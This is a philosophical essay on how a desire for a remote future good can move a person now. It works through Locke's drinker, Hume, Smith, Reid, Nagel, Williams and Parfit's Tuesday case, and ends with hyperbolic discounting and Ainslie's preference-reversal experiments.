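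A person cannot suspend a desire at every moment. Locke argued that once someone proposes an action to a man, he must will either to do it or to leave it undone (23). Leibniz answered that people often put off choosing, and cited the judges of the Areopagus in Athens, who adjourned a difficult case for a hundred years. Locke limited his claim to actions "presently to be done" in the fifth edition of the *Essay*, which was published after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may also have had in mind only what a person is already doing. A man who is walking must will either to go on or to stop, but a man in a chair can leave it undecided whether to get up. If so, the drinker had better suspend his desire before he leaves the house, because once he is on the road he must will either to go on or to turn back.

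### The drinker's evening

At half past eight the drinker is tired and thirsty, and he misses his friends. He also believes that his health at seventy matters more than tonight's wine, but he feels no unease about it. If nothing changes, he will go out at nine.

Suppose he puts off deciding for a quarter of an hour. He asks himself what the evening will lead to, including the headache and the bill, and whether he wants the wine or mostly the company. He imagines being seventy and walking to the river with his grandchildren, and then being seventy and too ill to leave his bed. On Locke's account, he begins to mind the prospect of missing those walks, and this new uneasiness competes with his thirst. His desire for the tavern may also shrink a little if he notices that what he misses is conversation, which he could have with his sister round the corner.

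At nine the drinker's will follows whichever uneasiness is stronger. On the first evening that will probably be the thirst, which years of habit have strengthened, while he has longed for the river for only fifteen minutes. This must be why Locke asks for repeated contemplation. The best time for it is presumably the morning, when the drinker isn't thirsty. After weeks of this, he can use the pause at half past eight to recall a desire he has already built up. Locke also recommends that people make resolutions they can keep (53), which probably rules out vowing with a hangover to give up drink forever.

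Locke therefore blames the drinker for his haste. The drinker could have paused at half past eight, and he could have thought about his health the week before. In Locke's view, a man who has spoiled his own palate by choosing too quickly is responsible for the sickness that follows (56).

### Acquiring a taste

Thinking about his liver may keep the drinker sober for an evening, but he will not enjoy the evening much. Locke's slower remedy is to change what one finds pleasant (69). He says that people may neglect bread or tobacco because they don't care for them, even when they believe these are good for their health (tobacco is in fact harmful). Reasoning leads them to try these things, and habit makes them pleasant.

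An action can please in itself or because of its end. A man may eat a well-seasoned dish simply because he likes it. Thinking of his health is enough to make him swallow a nasty potion more willingly, but Locke says that pleasure in the action itself comes mostly from doing it often.

In *Does Locke Have an Akrasia Problem?*, Moauro and Rickless (2019) stress that for Locke a desire depends on a person's relish as well as his judgment (57), and that fashion, education and habit shape relishes. So a drunkard could suspend his desire, examine it fairly, conclude that he ought to stay sober, and still go to the tavern. To stay sober, he would have to change his habits too.

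If the drinker takes the canal path every evening for a year, he will probably come to like it, and he will no longer have to think about being seventy in order to go. Habit will make his walks more reliable, but they will no longer be evidence that he wants a remote good. Contemplation gives him a present desire for something remote, whereas practice gives him a present pleasure that happens to serve it, like the pleasure of the woman who runs because she likes the quiet. Locke could recommend both because he was advising people how to live.

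### Pain, passion and contentment

Locke admits some limits to examination. He says that the pain of the rack, or a violent fit of love or anger, can leave a person no liberty to think, and that God will judge such a person mercifully (53). He adds that bodily torment has often driven people from their religion, and that there were recent examples in a neighbouring country (57). He presumably meant France and its Protestants.

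Locke is stricter about everyday passions. He says no one should claim to be unable to govern them, because what a man can do before a prince he can also do alone (53). This argument is weaker than it looks, because a man who keeps his temper in front of a prince is usually afraid of the prince, and on Locke's own theory that fear is a fresh uneasiness that may outweigh the anger. When he is alone, he has the anger without the fear. Locke also mentions the presence of God, but that will frighten the man only if he thinks of it.

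Contentment, though painless, can keep people from desiring remote goods. People do not desire even a great good if they think they can be happy without it (43), and someone who is content does not want to risk a change (59). If the good is in fact necessary to their happiness, this is a mistake, and Locke thinks the mistake has great influence, though people perhaps take little notice of it (67–68). Examination ought to correct it, but a contented person has little reason to start examining. A man of thirty who eats badly but feels well, for example, has no discomfort like a drinker's hangovers to make him reconsider.

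Examination may also leave a drinker preferring the wine. Locke approves of a physician who told a patient with sore eyes that wine was good for him if he got more pleasure from tasting it than from seeing (54). If there were no life after this one, Locke thought, people with different tastes could choose different things and all choose rightly (55). A drinker who carefully considers liver failure and still prefers the tavern would then have done all that Locke asks. Locke would want him to consider heaven and hell too, because he believed that they would decide the choice for anyone who thought about them (70). For a reader who doesn't share that belief, examination can raise a desire for a remote good only as far as the person's tastes allow.

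### What moves anyone to suspend

Locke holds that uneasiness moves people to act, and suspending a desire is an act. So some uneasiness ought to keep the drinker in his chair, but his strongest uneasiness at half past eight is his thirst. Locke says that the most pressing uneasiness wins "for the most part, but not always" (47), and he offers suspension as the exception without explaining how it is possible.

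In *On happiness in Locke's decision-making theory*, Sasaki describes a dilemma that Tito Magri tried to solve. If a particular desire has to prompt suspension, whether a person suspends depends on luck, since he may not have that desire when he needs it. If nothing prompts suspension, Locke has abandoned his view that something always determines the will. Sasaki reports that Vere Chappell accepted that nothing prompts suspension and concluded that it does not fit the rest of Locke's theory.

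Chappell's answer has some appeal, because a person who stops to think often feels that he just stopped. But it commits Locke to an act of will without a motive, in a chapter that is largely about what motivates the will. It also makes it hard to explain why cautious people pause more often than rash ones.

Magri thought that a general desire for happiness prompts suspension. The text supports him, since Locke calls our natural inclination to happiness "an obligation and motive" to take care not to miss it (52). Everyone always has this desire, so on his account suspension no longer depends on luck. But a desire that never varies cannot by itself explain why the drinker pauses on Monday and not on Tuesday.

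Magri's own worry was that, as he reads Locke, the desire for happiness has a force of its own that Locke never explains, and every other desire gets its force from it. Sasaki replies that the desire for happiness was never unique to suspension. Locke had already called it an innate practical principle in the first edition, and in the second he says that people get rid of pain first because pain keeps them from being happy. This makes Locke more consistent, but if the desire for happiness is behind both the drinker's going out and his staying in, it does not explain why he does one rather than the other.

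Leisinger (2021), in *Locke on the Motivation to Suspend Desire*, proposes a more definite motive, the desire to avoid the evils that might come from acting hastily. Unlike the general desire for happiness, this desire varies in strength with the situation. A man who once bought a lame horse in a hurry will feel it strongly at his next horse fair, but hardly at all when he is buying bread.

Leisinger also rejects the common assumption that the desire behind suspension must be the person's most pressing one. If it had to be, the drinker could hold back his thirst only when his fear of a mistake was already stronger. He would then be in little danger, and the people who most need to suspend would be unable to.

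We still need to explain how a weaker desire can prevail. Perhaps the two desires do not directly conflict. Staying in his chair for a quarter of an hour only delays the drinker's wine, and a slight worry may be enough to make him wait when it would never be enough to make him go without. Locke does not say this, and his rule about the most pressing uneasiness would need some loosening to allow it. But people do find it easier to postpone a pleasure than to give it up. With that addition, Leisinger's answer seems the best of the three, because it gives suspension a present motive whose object is a possible future harm.

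### Acting against one's own judgment

Locke's drunkard seems to show that a drinker can examine his desire, judge that he ought to stay in, and still go out. But in the fifth edition Locke added that everyone has "to be determined in willing by his own Thought and Judgment" about what is best for him to do (48). He also says that only a wrong judgment could lead a man to willingly put anything bitter into his own drink (62). If judgment always determines the will, the drunkard must have judged in favour of the tavern, so his sin comes from his understanding after all, as Molyneux had complained.

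Glauser proposes that the drunkard's desire conflicts only with his judgment about which good is greater. For Locke, people desire a good only if they take it to be part of their happiness, and Glauser thinks the drunkard has not yet grasped how necessary sobriety is to his own. Further examination would teach him this and strengthen his desire for sobriety. Moauro and Rickless object that the drunkard resolves to be sober. He would not do so unless he wanted to be sober, and on Locke's theory he would not want that unless he already judged sobriety to be part of his happiness. The objection is good but not fatal, because a man can know that something matters to his happiness and still underrate how much.

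Moauro and Rickless instead distinguish judgments about present happiness from judgments about future happiness. The drunkard correctly judges both that he must be sober to be happy later and that he must get rid of his thirst to be happy now. In 2019 they held that only judgments about present happiness move the will directly.

Matthew Leisinger replied in 2020 with the example of someone who books a massage for tomorrow. On this reading, he said, looking forward to the massage is not enough unless the person also judges that booking it is necessary to his happiness now. Rickless and Moauro answer that he might feel uneasy at the thought of missing it and book it to stop feeling uneasy. But they concede that he already wants tomorrow's massage and should not also need a desire for ease today in order to book it. They now think that judgments of future happiness can move the will on their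 own. But the desires these judgments produce are often weaker than the good deserves, whereas a desire to escape a present pain always matches the pain.

They were right to change their view. The earlier one came close to making relief the object of every desire that moves us, but the person on the telephone wants a massage rather than relief.

Leisinger's own explanation is that the drunkard contradicts himself. He judges that sobriety is the greater good and also that relief from thirst matters more to his happiness. Since Locke measures both goodness and happiness by pleasure, these judgments cannot both be true. Rickless and Moauro find this explanation incredible. They say that people believe contradictory things only when they fail to notice the contradiction, and that this one is too obvious to miss.

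Yet people often say "I know it's bad for me, but I can't be happy without it", and nobody thinks they are insane. Locke uses "happiness" both for the utmost pleasure and for mere contentment. A drunkard might judge that sobriety would bring him more pleasure in the long run and that he cannot be content tonight without a drink. These judgments are consistent, and the second closely resembles what Moauro and Rickless call a judgment of present happiness. So Leisinger's view is closer to theirs than it appears, though the two sides still disagree about whether the drunkard has made a mistake. Locke's statement that the drunkard sees and acknowledges the greater good favours Moauro and Rickless. His long catalogue of wrong judgments (58–68) gives Leisinger some support, but Moauro and Rickless argue that much of it concerns people who misjudge the size of distant goods, and that such people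 are mistaken rather than weak-willed.

Rickless and Moauro take the sentence from the fifth edition to be about a third kind of judgment, a practical one about what to do now, which follows the strength of a person's desires at the time. Locke's letters to Limborch support this reading. In a passage that Rickless and Moauro quote, Locke warns Limborch not to confuse this last judgment with a mature and right one, because it may spring from a sudden impulse. So the drunkard can conclude that the thing to do now is go to the tavern, without changing his mind about his health.

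This removes the contradiction but raises a problem about liberty. Locke says in the same section that people would not be free if anything but their own judgment determined their wills, and Leisinger relies on this passage when he argues that liberty is more than doing as one wills. If the last judgment only follows the strongest desire, the kleptomaniac makes one too, and it is hard to see how it gives him any liberty. Locke may have had different cases in mind. Some judgment always comes just before the will acts, but it is likely to be the kind Locke praises only if the person has paused to examine the choice.

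### The concern that comes first

Locke's mechanism works only in a person who already wants to be happy. Without that desire, he would not worry about acting hastily, and learning that health was part of his happiness would give him no reason to want it more. Examination can direct his desire for happiness toward health rather than wine, but it does not create that desire. Locke thought that nature had put it into everyone, so he did not have to ask what would happen without it.

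The concern must also reach beyond the present. Locke assumes that it does when he writes that, "the present moment not being our eternity", people look past whatever they are enjoying (39). A drinker who did not care what happened to him after tonight could picture himself ill at seventy in every detail, and it would be like picturing a stranger's illness. Locke gives no reason to think that picturing it for longer would help him.

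## Whether concern for one's future needs a present desire

Locke took it for granted that people care about their later lives, and philosophers after him have disagreed about what this concern is. Some think it is a desire like any other, which most people happen to have, and that someone without it would have no motive now to provide for himself at seventy. Others think that the prospect of being ill at seventy is a reason to act now, and that recognizing this reason can move someone who did not already have such a desire.

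### Hume's calm passions

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise*, argues that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. It either works out relations between ideas, as mathematics does, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up a customer's account only because he wants to know what sum will settle it. Knowledge of causes likewise affects what a man does only if he already cares about the cause or the effect. A man who fears gout will avoid whatever he learns brings it on, but if he cares about neither port nor gout, learning that port causes gout will not change what he does.

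Hume infers that reason cannot restrain a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that. On his view, when a drinker's better judgment seems to resist his thirst, one passion is really opposing another.

Concern for one's future rarely feels like a desire. Unlike thirst, the thought that one had better stay in is hardly a sensation at all. Hume replies that some passions are calm and "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling". They include the love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good as such. He says people mistake these passions for reason because reasoning is calm too.

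Hume thinks a calm passion can still be strong, and he calls it strength of mind when a person's calm passions prevail over his violent ones, though he thinks nobody has it on every occasion. He complains that philosophers had assumed only one principle influences the will. People often knowingly act against their interest, so the greatest good in view does not always move them. They also often resist a violent passion for the sake of their plans, so present uneasiness is not the only thing that moves them. Hume does not name Locke here, but the two views he rejects are those of the first and second editions of Locke's Essay.

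Locke could answer that anyone who resists a violent passion must feel some other uneasiness. But he would then have to explain how a discomfort the person barely notices outweighs one he notices very much. Hume avoids this problem because he does not measure a motive's strength by how it feels.

One of Hume's supporting arguments, however, would make it impossible to desire a remote good. He says that a passion represents nothing, and that his being angry no more refers to another object than his being over five feet tall does. But people are angry at someone or about something. If a wish to be well at seventy did not refer to being seventy, nothing would distinguish it from a wish for a new hat. Hume can give up this claim and keep most of his argument, which requires only that desires be neither true nor false. Desires can refer to things and still be neither, because a person can wish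 for something without asserting that it is so.

### Desires as dispositions

Hume describes desires partly by how they feel, though he thinks some are barely felt. Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defines them by what they do. A man who finds his back door open stops believing that it is locked, but if he wants it locked, he goes on wanting that and turns the key. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires have different *directions of fit*, because people adjust their beliefs to fit the world but try to change the world to fit their desires. For Smith, a desire is a set of dispositions to act in certain ways, given certain beliefs.

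Smith argues that anyone with a motive has a goal. Having a goal means being disposed to make the world fit it, and that disposition is a desire. He concludes that nobody has a motive without a desire.

This account drops Locke's requirement that a motive be felt, and it allows a desire to last for decades. A thirty-year-old woman absorbed in a crossword can want to be well at seventy, because she would still turn down a cigarette if someone offered her one. She has the desire now, as Locke's argument about absent things requires, even though she is not thinking about her future health or feeling any desire for it.

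Explaining conduct by a disposition is informative, though it can seem empty. If a glass broke because it was fragile, it did not take an unusually hard blow to break it. We would still want to know what made the glass fragile, and Smith's account similarly leaves open where a desire comes from.

Smith's argument may also prove too little. He recognizes that hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit as desires, so he restates the theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", a broad term from Donald Davidson. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare include a warning that if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course there is a desire behind every act. The broad reading of Locke's "uneasiness" had the same defect. A reply to Smith from the same year, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), makes the related complaint that he neither makes the central issue between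 the two sides clear nor settles it.

Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger theory. He holds that action requires only a desire and a belief about means, and that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises. The theory would be false if someone reasoned from beliefs alone to a new desire.

### Reid's good upon the whole

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought that reason often moves people to act for their future good. In *The Principles of Action*, the third of his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he distinguished the appetites and affections, which people share with animals, from motives that only a rational creature can have. One of these is a regard for our *good upon the whole*. To form the idea of such a good, a person has to consider an action's near and distant consequences together and judge whether they contain more good than ill.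 An animal cannot do this. Reid held that once people have the idea, their constitution leads them to seek the good and avoid the ill. Reason therefore gives them an end as well as the means to it.

The motive Reid describes is close to Hume's general appetite for good, since both are calm and concern the whole of a person's life. Reid complained that Hume could put reason under the passions only because he called every motive a passion. Reid had a point, but the two also disagreed about what being rational involves. Hume thought a person could understand perfectly what would be good for him and not care. Reid thought that seeking that good is part of being rational, so such a person's reason would be defective.

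Reid did not think concern for one's future good was always a strong enough motive. He observed that few people can see far enough ahead to judge their good correctly, and that a present sense of duty often influences people more than a doubtful view of distant good. So he thought people needed both this concern and a sense of duty.

### Learning Italian in March

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel argued that a future good can supply its own motive. In one of his examples, a woman is going to Italy in July and will want to speak Italian then. It is now March, and she has no wish to speak it and finds the grammar book boring. Nagel thinks she has a reason to start learning anyway.

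His first premise is that reasons are general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, he takes a reason to be a feature *R* such that everyone has some reason to promote any event that has *R*. Other reasons may outweigh this one. In the traveller's case, *R* might be that speaking Italian would let her talk to her hosts.

Nagel's next premise is that reasons hold regardless of tense, and the formula does not mention the present. If there will be a reason in July to promote her speaking Italian, there is a reason to promote it, and going to a class in March promotes it. Adrian Piper explains in *Nagel's Internalism* that, on this premise, the holiday is a reason to learn Italian now, to speak it fluently on arrival, and to enrol in a beginners' course at the university.

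Nagel argues that a reason applies before its date arrives because a person lasts through time. July is as real a part of the traveller's life as March. If she said in March "I shall have a reason in July" and considered the matter closed, she would be treating the woman at the dinner table in July as someone else.

These premises establish only what she has reason to do. To explain how she comes to attend the class, Nagel also needs the premise that sincerely judging that one has a reason to act can itself move one to act. If her judgment about July is of this kind, it can move her in March. She makes the judgment in March, so nothing in the future has to act on her.

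Nagel accepts that the traveller wants to enrol when she does so. But he distinguishes desires that come over people, such as hunger, from *motivated* desires, which people arrive at by thinking. A hungry man who finds the refrigerator empty forms a motivated desire to go shopping, and whatever explains that desire also explains the trip. The traveller's desire to enrol is motivated too, but Nagel traces it to a reason given by what she will want in July. Her being moved to enrol justifies saying that she wants to, but it does not follow that this desire moved her.

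This is a good reply to Smith's argument, which shows at most that a desire is always present when someone acts. Smith's argument leaves open whether a reason produced that desire. It is less clear that Nagel has found a case where a reason produced a desire without help from an earlier desire.

### Replies on Hume's side

The traveller probably already wanted her holiday to go well when she first thought of learning Italian. If so, that desire and the belief that Italian would help can together make her want to enrol, just as hunger and an empty refrigerator make a man want to shop. Her boredom with the grammar book does not show that she lacks the desire for a good holiday.

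Nagel could reply that a person who provides for her future holidays has no separate desire for good holidays. She just recognizes that her later wants are hers, and acts accordingly. But on Smith's account, a lasting tendency to provide for one's later wants is a desire that those wants be satisfied. If we use "desire" as Smith does, Nagel has described a desire that rational people have. The remaining question is whether someone could lack it and still be rational.

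Nagel also argues that the desire theory, on which only present desires give reasons, has absurd results, which MacIntosh (2001) lists in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*. On this theory, a person might have no reason to prepare for something she knows she will want. She might have a reason to prepare for something she knows she will have reason not to do when the time comes, or even to do today what she will have reason to undo tomorrow.

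MacIntosh replies that a rational person's present desires limit which desires she can come to have. If wanting something makes her likely to pursue it, then to satisfy that desire she should keep it. Occasionally she should drop it instead, as when a man wants to be attractive to women and his wanting this puts them off. Her later desires therefore develop from her earlier ones in ways the earlier ones justify, and the two should seldom conflict badly. MacIntosh adds that demanding more prudence than this would disrespect the person she is now.

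His argument works well for desires that people reason themselves into, but people do not reason themselves into the aches of old age, or into minding them. A man of thirty may have no desire that justifies the desires he will have at seventy, and people most want an account of prudence for cases like this.

Nagel's second objection uses the example of a person who wants today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but knows that he will not want it then. Nagel thinks it would be irrational to act on this desire. The defender of Hume cannot refuse to count present desires for future things, because his account of prudence depends on them. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) argues that Hume's view can account for both prudent conduct and conduct like that in the persimmon case. A natural first reply is that the man presumably also wants not to waste his money or eat something he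 dislikes, and these present desires will usually outweigh his desire for the persimmon. If he has no such desires, his conduct is peculiar but less obviously irrational.

David Sobel, who also thinks that reasons come from desires, accepts something close to Nagel's conclusion. He proposes that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to make getting it easier. This gives the traveller a reason to enrol that depends on her desire in July. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, objects that Sobel assumes future concerns already count when he defends the principle by saying that following it serves our concerns. Shemmer also doubts that future concerns always count now. Suppose a scholar expects to lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. It seems odd that he must start working now toward a fortune he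 sees no point in.

Sobel, like Nagel, appeals to a person's identity over time. Shemmer answers that his birthday ten years from now will be his own, but this gives him no reason to celebrate it today. The comparison is less damaging to Nagel, whose formula concerns promoting events. Celebrating a birthday ten years early is no use, but one might have a reason to book a restaurant now if it fills up that far ahead. The scholar is a harder case for Nagel, because saving today would certainly promote what he will want.

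### Williams on where deliberation starts

Bernard Williams took a position between these two in his essay *Internal and External Reasons*. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from motives the person already has. But he defined both motives and deliberation broadly. Motives include loyalties, projects and habits of feeling. Deliberation includes finding means to an end, working out what would make an evening entertaining, arranging plans so they don't clash, and deciding which of two things matters more. It also includes imagination, which can create or destroy desires.

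Suppose the traveller doesn't care how her holiday goes. She then imagines sitting at dinner next to her host's mother, who speaks only Italian, and finds that she would hate to have nothing to say to her. She now has a new motive to learn Italian. It came from something she already cared about, perhaps not seeming rude. If the dinner had involved nothing she cared about, Williams would say that she had no reason to learn, however useful Italian would later be to her.

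Williams's view fits what Locke expected from examination. It also partly agrees with Nagel's, since it allows that a motive for the future need not exist before someone thinks about it.

It is hard to say what counts as an existing motive. A man who has never thought about whales hears a recording of one and wants to protect them. If he had no relevant desire before, imagination has given him a motive that didn't come from an existing one. If his disposition to be moved by whale song counts as an existing motive, then every new motive comes from an existing one, and Williams's limit excludes nothing. The limit is meaningful only if we can say what a person cares about before seeing what moves him.

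### The man who ignores Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those on Tuesdays. On a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone. But on any other day he would choose an agonizing operation on the coming Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar.

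Hume has no ground for calling a man unreasonable for being indifferent to future pain that falls on one particular day of the week. For Hume, a passion is unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief or the person chooses means that will not work, and neither is true here. Smith's account explains the man's behavior easily enough, since he is disposed to avoid future pain only if it falls on the other six days. His case is harder for Reid, because the man understands his good upon the whole as well as anyone, yet does not seek all of it. Reid could answer that real people are not made like this.

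On Nagel's view, the man has a reason on Monday to avoid Tuesday's pain, because it will be his pain. If he denies this, he overlooks a reason. If he accepts it and still books the operation for Tuesday, he fails to act on his own judgment. Williams would ask whether the man could come to care about Tuesday by reasoning from his concern for the other days, or by picturing the operation. But Parfit has stipulated that the man already knows the facts. If picturing the operation made him anxious on Monday, he would no longer fit Parfit's description.

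Parfit thinks the man's pattern of concern is irrational, because the fact that agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it to a mild pain. He objects to caring less about an equal pain because of an arbitrary line. The same criticism applies to a man who cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. Parfit does not object to strange desires in general. He sees nothing irrational in liking cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk, and he even calls wanting parsley on the moon, an example from Nagel, an excellent whim.

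Sharon Street has defended Parfit's man who is indifferent to his future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) describes her argument. On one reading of the case, the man's preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday, so on Monday he may have to plot to keep himself from escaping on Tuesday. This offers a way to explain why he seems mad without finding a mistake in his reasoning, since sabotaging himself every week makes his life bad. But Parfit's complaint does not depend on the sabotage, because he thinks the preference is already irrational on Monday.

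Parfit uses the case to support a version of the *present-aim theory*, on which what a person has most reason to do depends on what he wants or values at the time. On the instrumental version, his reasons depend on his present desires as they are; on the deliberative version, they depend on what he would want if he knew the facts and thought clearly. These two versions give the same result for the Tuesday man, who already knows the facts. On the critical version, which Parfit prefers, some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required. The present-aim theory's main rival is the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself.

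The critical version is useful to someone who agrees with Hume about motives but dislikes his verdict on the Tuesday man. Shemmer imagines a young hiker who leaps between rocks at the edge of a cliff and says he does not care whether he ends up in a wheelchair. If concern for one's future is rationally required, the hiker has a reason to step back even though he has no desire to, but the theory does not explain what would make him do so.

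Shemmer suggests instead that people often fail to recognize what they care about now. This is plausible on the dispositional account. A hiker who tests each rock with his foot before jumping, for example, may care more about his legs than he admits.

### Work for results after death

An eighty-year-old lexicographer has reached the letter F in a dictionary that her successors will need another forty years to finish. She will never see it finished, but she works on it every morning and enjoys herself.

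A lexicographer may work on a dictionary that will not be finished until decades after her death. Hume can explain her motivation by her fondness for the language or for the people who will use the book, and Smith can explain it by a desire that, as a disposition, can persist without future satisfaction. The present-aim theory gives her a reason to work because she wants the dictionary finished. The self-interest theory gives her one only if the work is good for her now or the finished dictionary can benefit her decades after she dies.

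Nagel's argument about the traveller doesn't cover the lexicographer, because in forty years she will not want anything. To cover her, he needs the next argument in his book, that reasons hold regardless of whose they are as well as regardless of date. The needs of someone looking up "zither" in forty years would then give her a reason today. This is a much larger claim than the one about prudence, since a person can accept that her own later wants concern her and still ask why a stranger's should. Reid would need a similar addition, because a regard for one's own good upon the whole doesn't obviously include concern for the people who will use the dictionary. He could appeal to duty or benevolence.

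Parfit held that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about. Luper argues in *Past Desires and the Dead* that this does not commit Parfit to concluding that, because the dead care about nothing, nobody should mind what happens to her projects after she dies. Luper thinks that inference rests on an equivocation. The lexicographer does differ from a grown man who once wanted to be a fireman, since he gave up his wish and she will still have hers when she dies. Whatever the answer, it concerns whether the finished book would matter for her sake and casts no doubt on what moves her to work on it.

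### Being moved and having a reason

Much of this dispute is about what people have reason to do. All sides agree that the Tuesday man books his operation and that the hiker jumps. Parfit thinks the man's choice is irrational and Hume does not, but neither expects that telling him it is irrational would change his mind. Nagel also does not claim that a reason moves everyone who has it.

The sides disagree about whether a person who had no concern for some part of her future can come to act for it simply because she has recognized a reason. Nagel and Reid think she can, Sinhababu thinks she cannot, and Williams thinks she can do so only if something she already cared about made the difference.

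After a bad winter, a woman might stop caring what becomes of her. Her dentist explains that in ten years she will want her teeth. She agrees, feels nothing in particular, and starts brushing them again. This looks like the case Nagel needs, but it is hard to rule out that she had cared about her teeth all along and that her low mood had kept her from acting on that desire. If she had shown no other concern for her future, before or after, that would count against such a hidden desire, but it would also make it rather surprising that she listened to the dentist.

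## How nearness reverses preferences and how plans resist it

At breakfast, a drinker who cares about his future prefers staying sober to drinking, but by nine in the evening his preference has reversed. One of the oldest explanations is that a good seems greater than it is when it is close in time, just as an object looks larger when it is near.

In Plato's *Protagoras* (in the 1924 translation), Socrates argues that nobody is overcome by pleasure while knowing better. He gets his listeners to agree that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. They call drink bad only because disease and poverty follow it, and they call painful medical treatment good only because health does. So a man "overcome by pleasure" has accepted a larger evil in exchange for a smaller good. Socrates thinks that a pleasure now and a pleasure later differ only in amount, so the man must have got the amounts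 wrong. He compares this mistake to the way things look larger and sounds seem louder when they are near, and says that an "art of measurement" would save us by making these appearances powerless.

Locke adds that the mistake ought to be obvious, because a future good will look its full size once it is present (63). He blames the narrowness of our minds, which can hardly enjoy two pleasures at once, or any pleasure during a pain (64). People therefore think whatever they are suffering now is the worst thing there is.

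Measuring may not be enough, though. A man standing close to a tree can know that the church tower behind it is taller, but the tree still fills more of his view. Locke's drunkard knows that health is the greater good and still wants the wine more. Socrates has to deny that such people exist, and his argument assumes that people always choose whatever they think contains more pleasure.

Hume, in *Of contiguity and distance in space and time*, explains the pull of near things without supposing any mistake. He says people think of near things more vividly, and vivid ideas move the passions more. A man will ignore talk about his condition in thirty years but listen to talk about tomorrow. Hume also thinks that distance in time weakens our concern more than distance in space. A merchant in England worries about his affairs in Jamaica, but few people worry about accidents twenty years away. Hume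 thinks this is because the parts of space exist together and we can picture them together, whereas each moment replaces the one before it.

Hume also noticed that the preference changes as the good approaches. In *Of the origin of government*, he says that when he thinks about something he will do in a year, he always resolves to prefer the greater good, whether or not it will then be the nearer one. As the time comes closer, a new inclination to the present good springs up and makes the resolution hard to keep. This is a *preference reversal*, a change from preferring the larger, later good to preferring the smaller, sooner one as the sooner one approaches.

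### When discounting produces a reversal

People can discount the future heavily without ever reversing a preference. Whether they reverse one depends on how a good's value falls with delay.

Under *exponential* discounting, each day of delay multiplies a good's value by the same factor, *δ*, which is between 0 and 1. The good's present value is *A* × *δ*^*D*, where *A* is its value if received immediately and *D* is the delay in days. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, the present value is *A*/(1 + *kD*), where a larger *k* means steeper discounting.

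Suppose a good worth 50 comes three days before a good worth 100. The table shows the present value of each as the smaller good approaches, with *k* = 1 per day and *δ* = 0.8.

| Days until the smaller good | Hyperbolic: smaller | Hyperbolic: larger | Exponential: smaller | Exponential: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 41.0 |
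| 0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

The hyperbolic discounter prefers the larger good until the smaller one is two days away, and then prefers the smaller one. The first day of delay takes away half of a good's value, but the eleventh takes away only a twelfth of what is left. The three extra days of waiting therefore matter much more when they begin now than when they begin in ten days. The exponential discounter values the larger good 2.4 per cent more than the smaller one, whatever the date.

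An exponential discounter can still be very impatient. With a discount factor of 0.7, the larger good is worth only 34.3 when the smaller one is at hand, and the person would choose the smaller one however far off both were. His preference might be foolish, but it would never reverse, so he would never resolve to wait for the larger good and then give in.

The hyperbolic formula is close to Plato's comparison, because an object's apparent size is roughly its height divided by its distance. If a twenty-metre tower stands thirty metres behind a ten-metre tree, the tower looks taller from far off, but the tree looks taller to anyone within thirty metres of it.

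In the early 1980s nearly all economists used the exponential formula for discounting, according to *Measuring Time Preferences*. Under this formula, a drinker called Cheever who prefers whiskey at noon to a productive evening or time with his daughter should prefer it at every other time too, so he would have no use for willpower. The example comes from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' piece on the psychiatrist George Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will*. Ainslie (2003) points out in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* that every other shape of discount curve sometimes predicts a reversal of preference. A reversal is therefore evidence against the exponential curve, but it doesn't prove that the curve is a hyperbola.

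### Pigeons, patients and students

In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) offered six hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. Pecking the green key gave a bird two seconds at a food hopper after a delay, while pecking the white key gave it four seconds but made it wait four seconds longer. Every trial lasted a minute whichever key the bird pecked, so choosing the smaller meal did not bring the next trial sooner.

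When the small meal came almost immediately, all six birds chose it. The experimenters then varied the delay before both meals, up to twelve seconds, over eleven months and 320 sessions. All six birds switched to the larger meal on most or all trials before the delay to the small one reached eight seconds. When the experimenters made the small meal almost immediate again, four birds returned to it, but two kept choosing the large one. Those two may have got used to the white key. Even so, the result is clear, and distrust of the experimenter presumably doesn't explain the pigeons' choices.

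In *The motives of the will*, Ainslie and Haendel (1983) asked 42 university students and 28 patients in treatment for substance abuse to imagine winning a prize that they could take as, say, $50 after some delay or $100 later still. Most people in both groups switched from the smaller prize to the larger one when both were delayed further. On a rough measure, the patients were hardly more impatient than the students, with 57 per cent of patients and 55 per cent of students either always taking the smaller prize or giving it up only when it was far away.

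The money was imaginary, and the procedure made reversals easy to find. The experimenters lengthened the delay before both prizes only for people who had just chosen the smaller one, and they stopped as soon as someone switched to the larger. Anyone who answered at random would soon appear to have reversed their preference.

These people also did something different from what the drinker does. In one sitting, they said what they wanted now and what they would want if everything came later. Nobody checked at the later date whether they had changed their minds.

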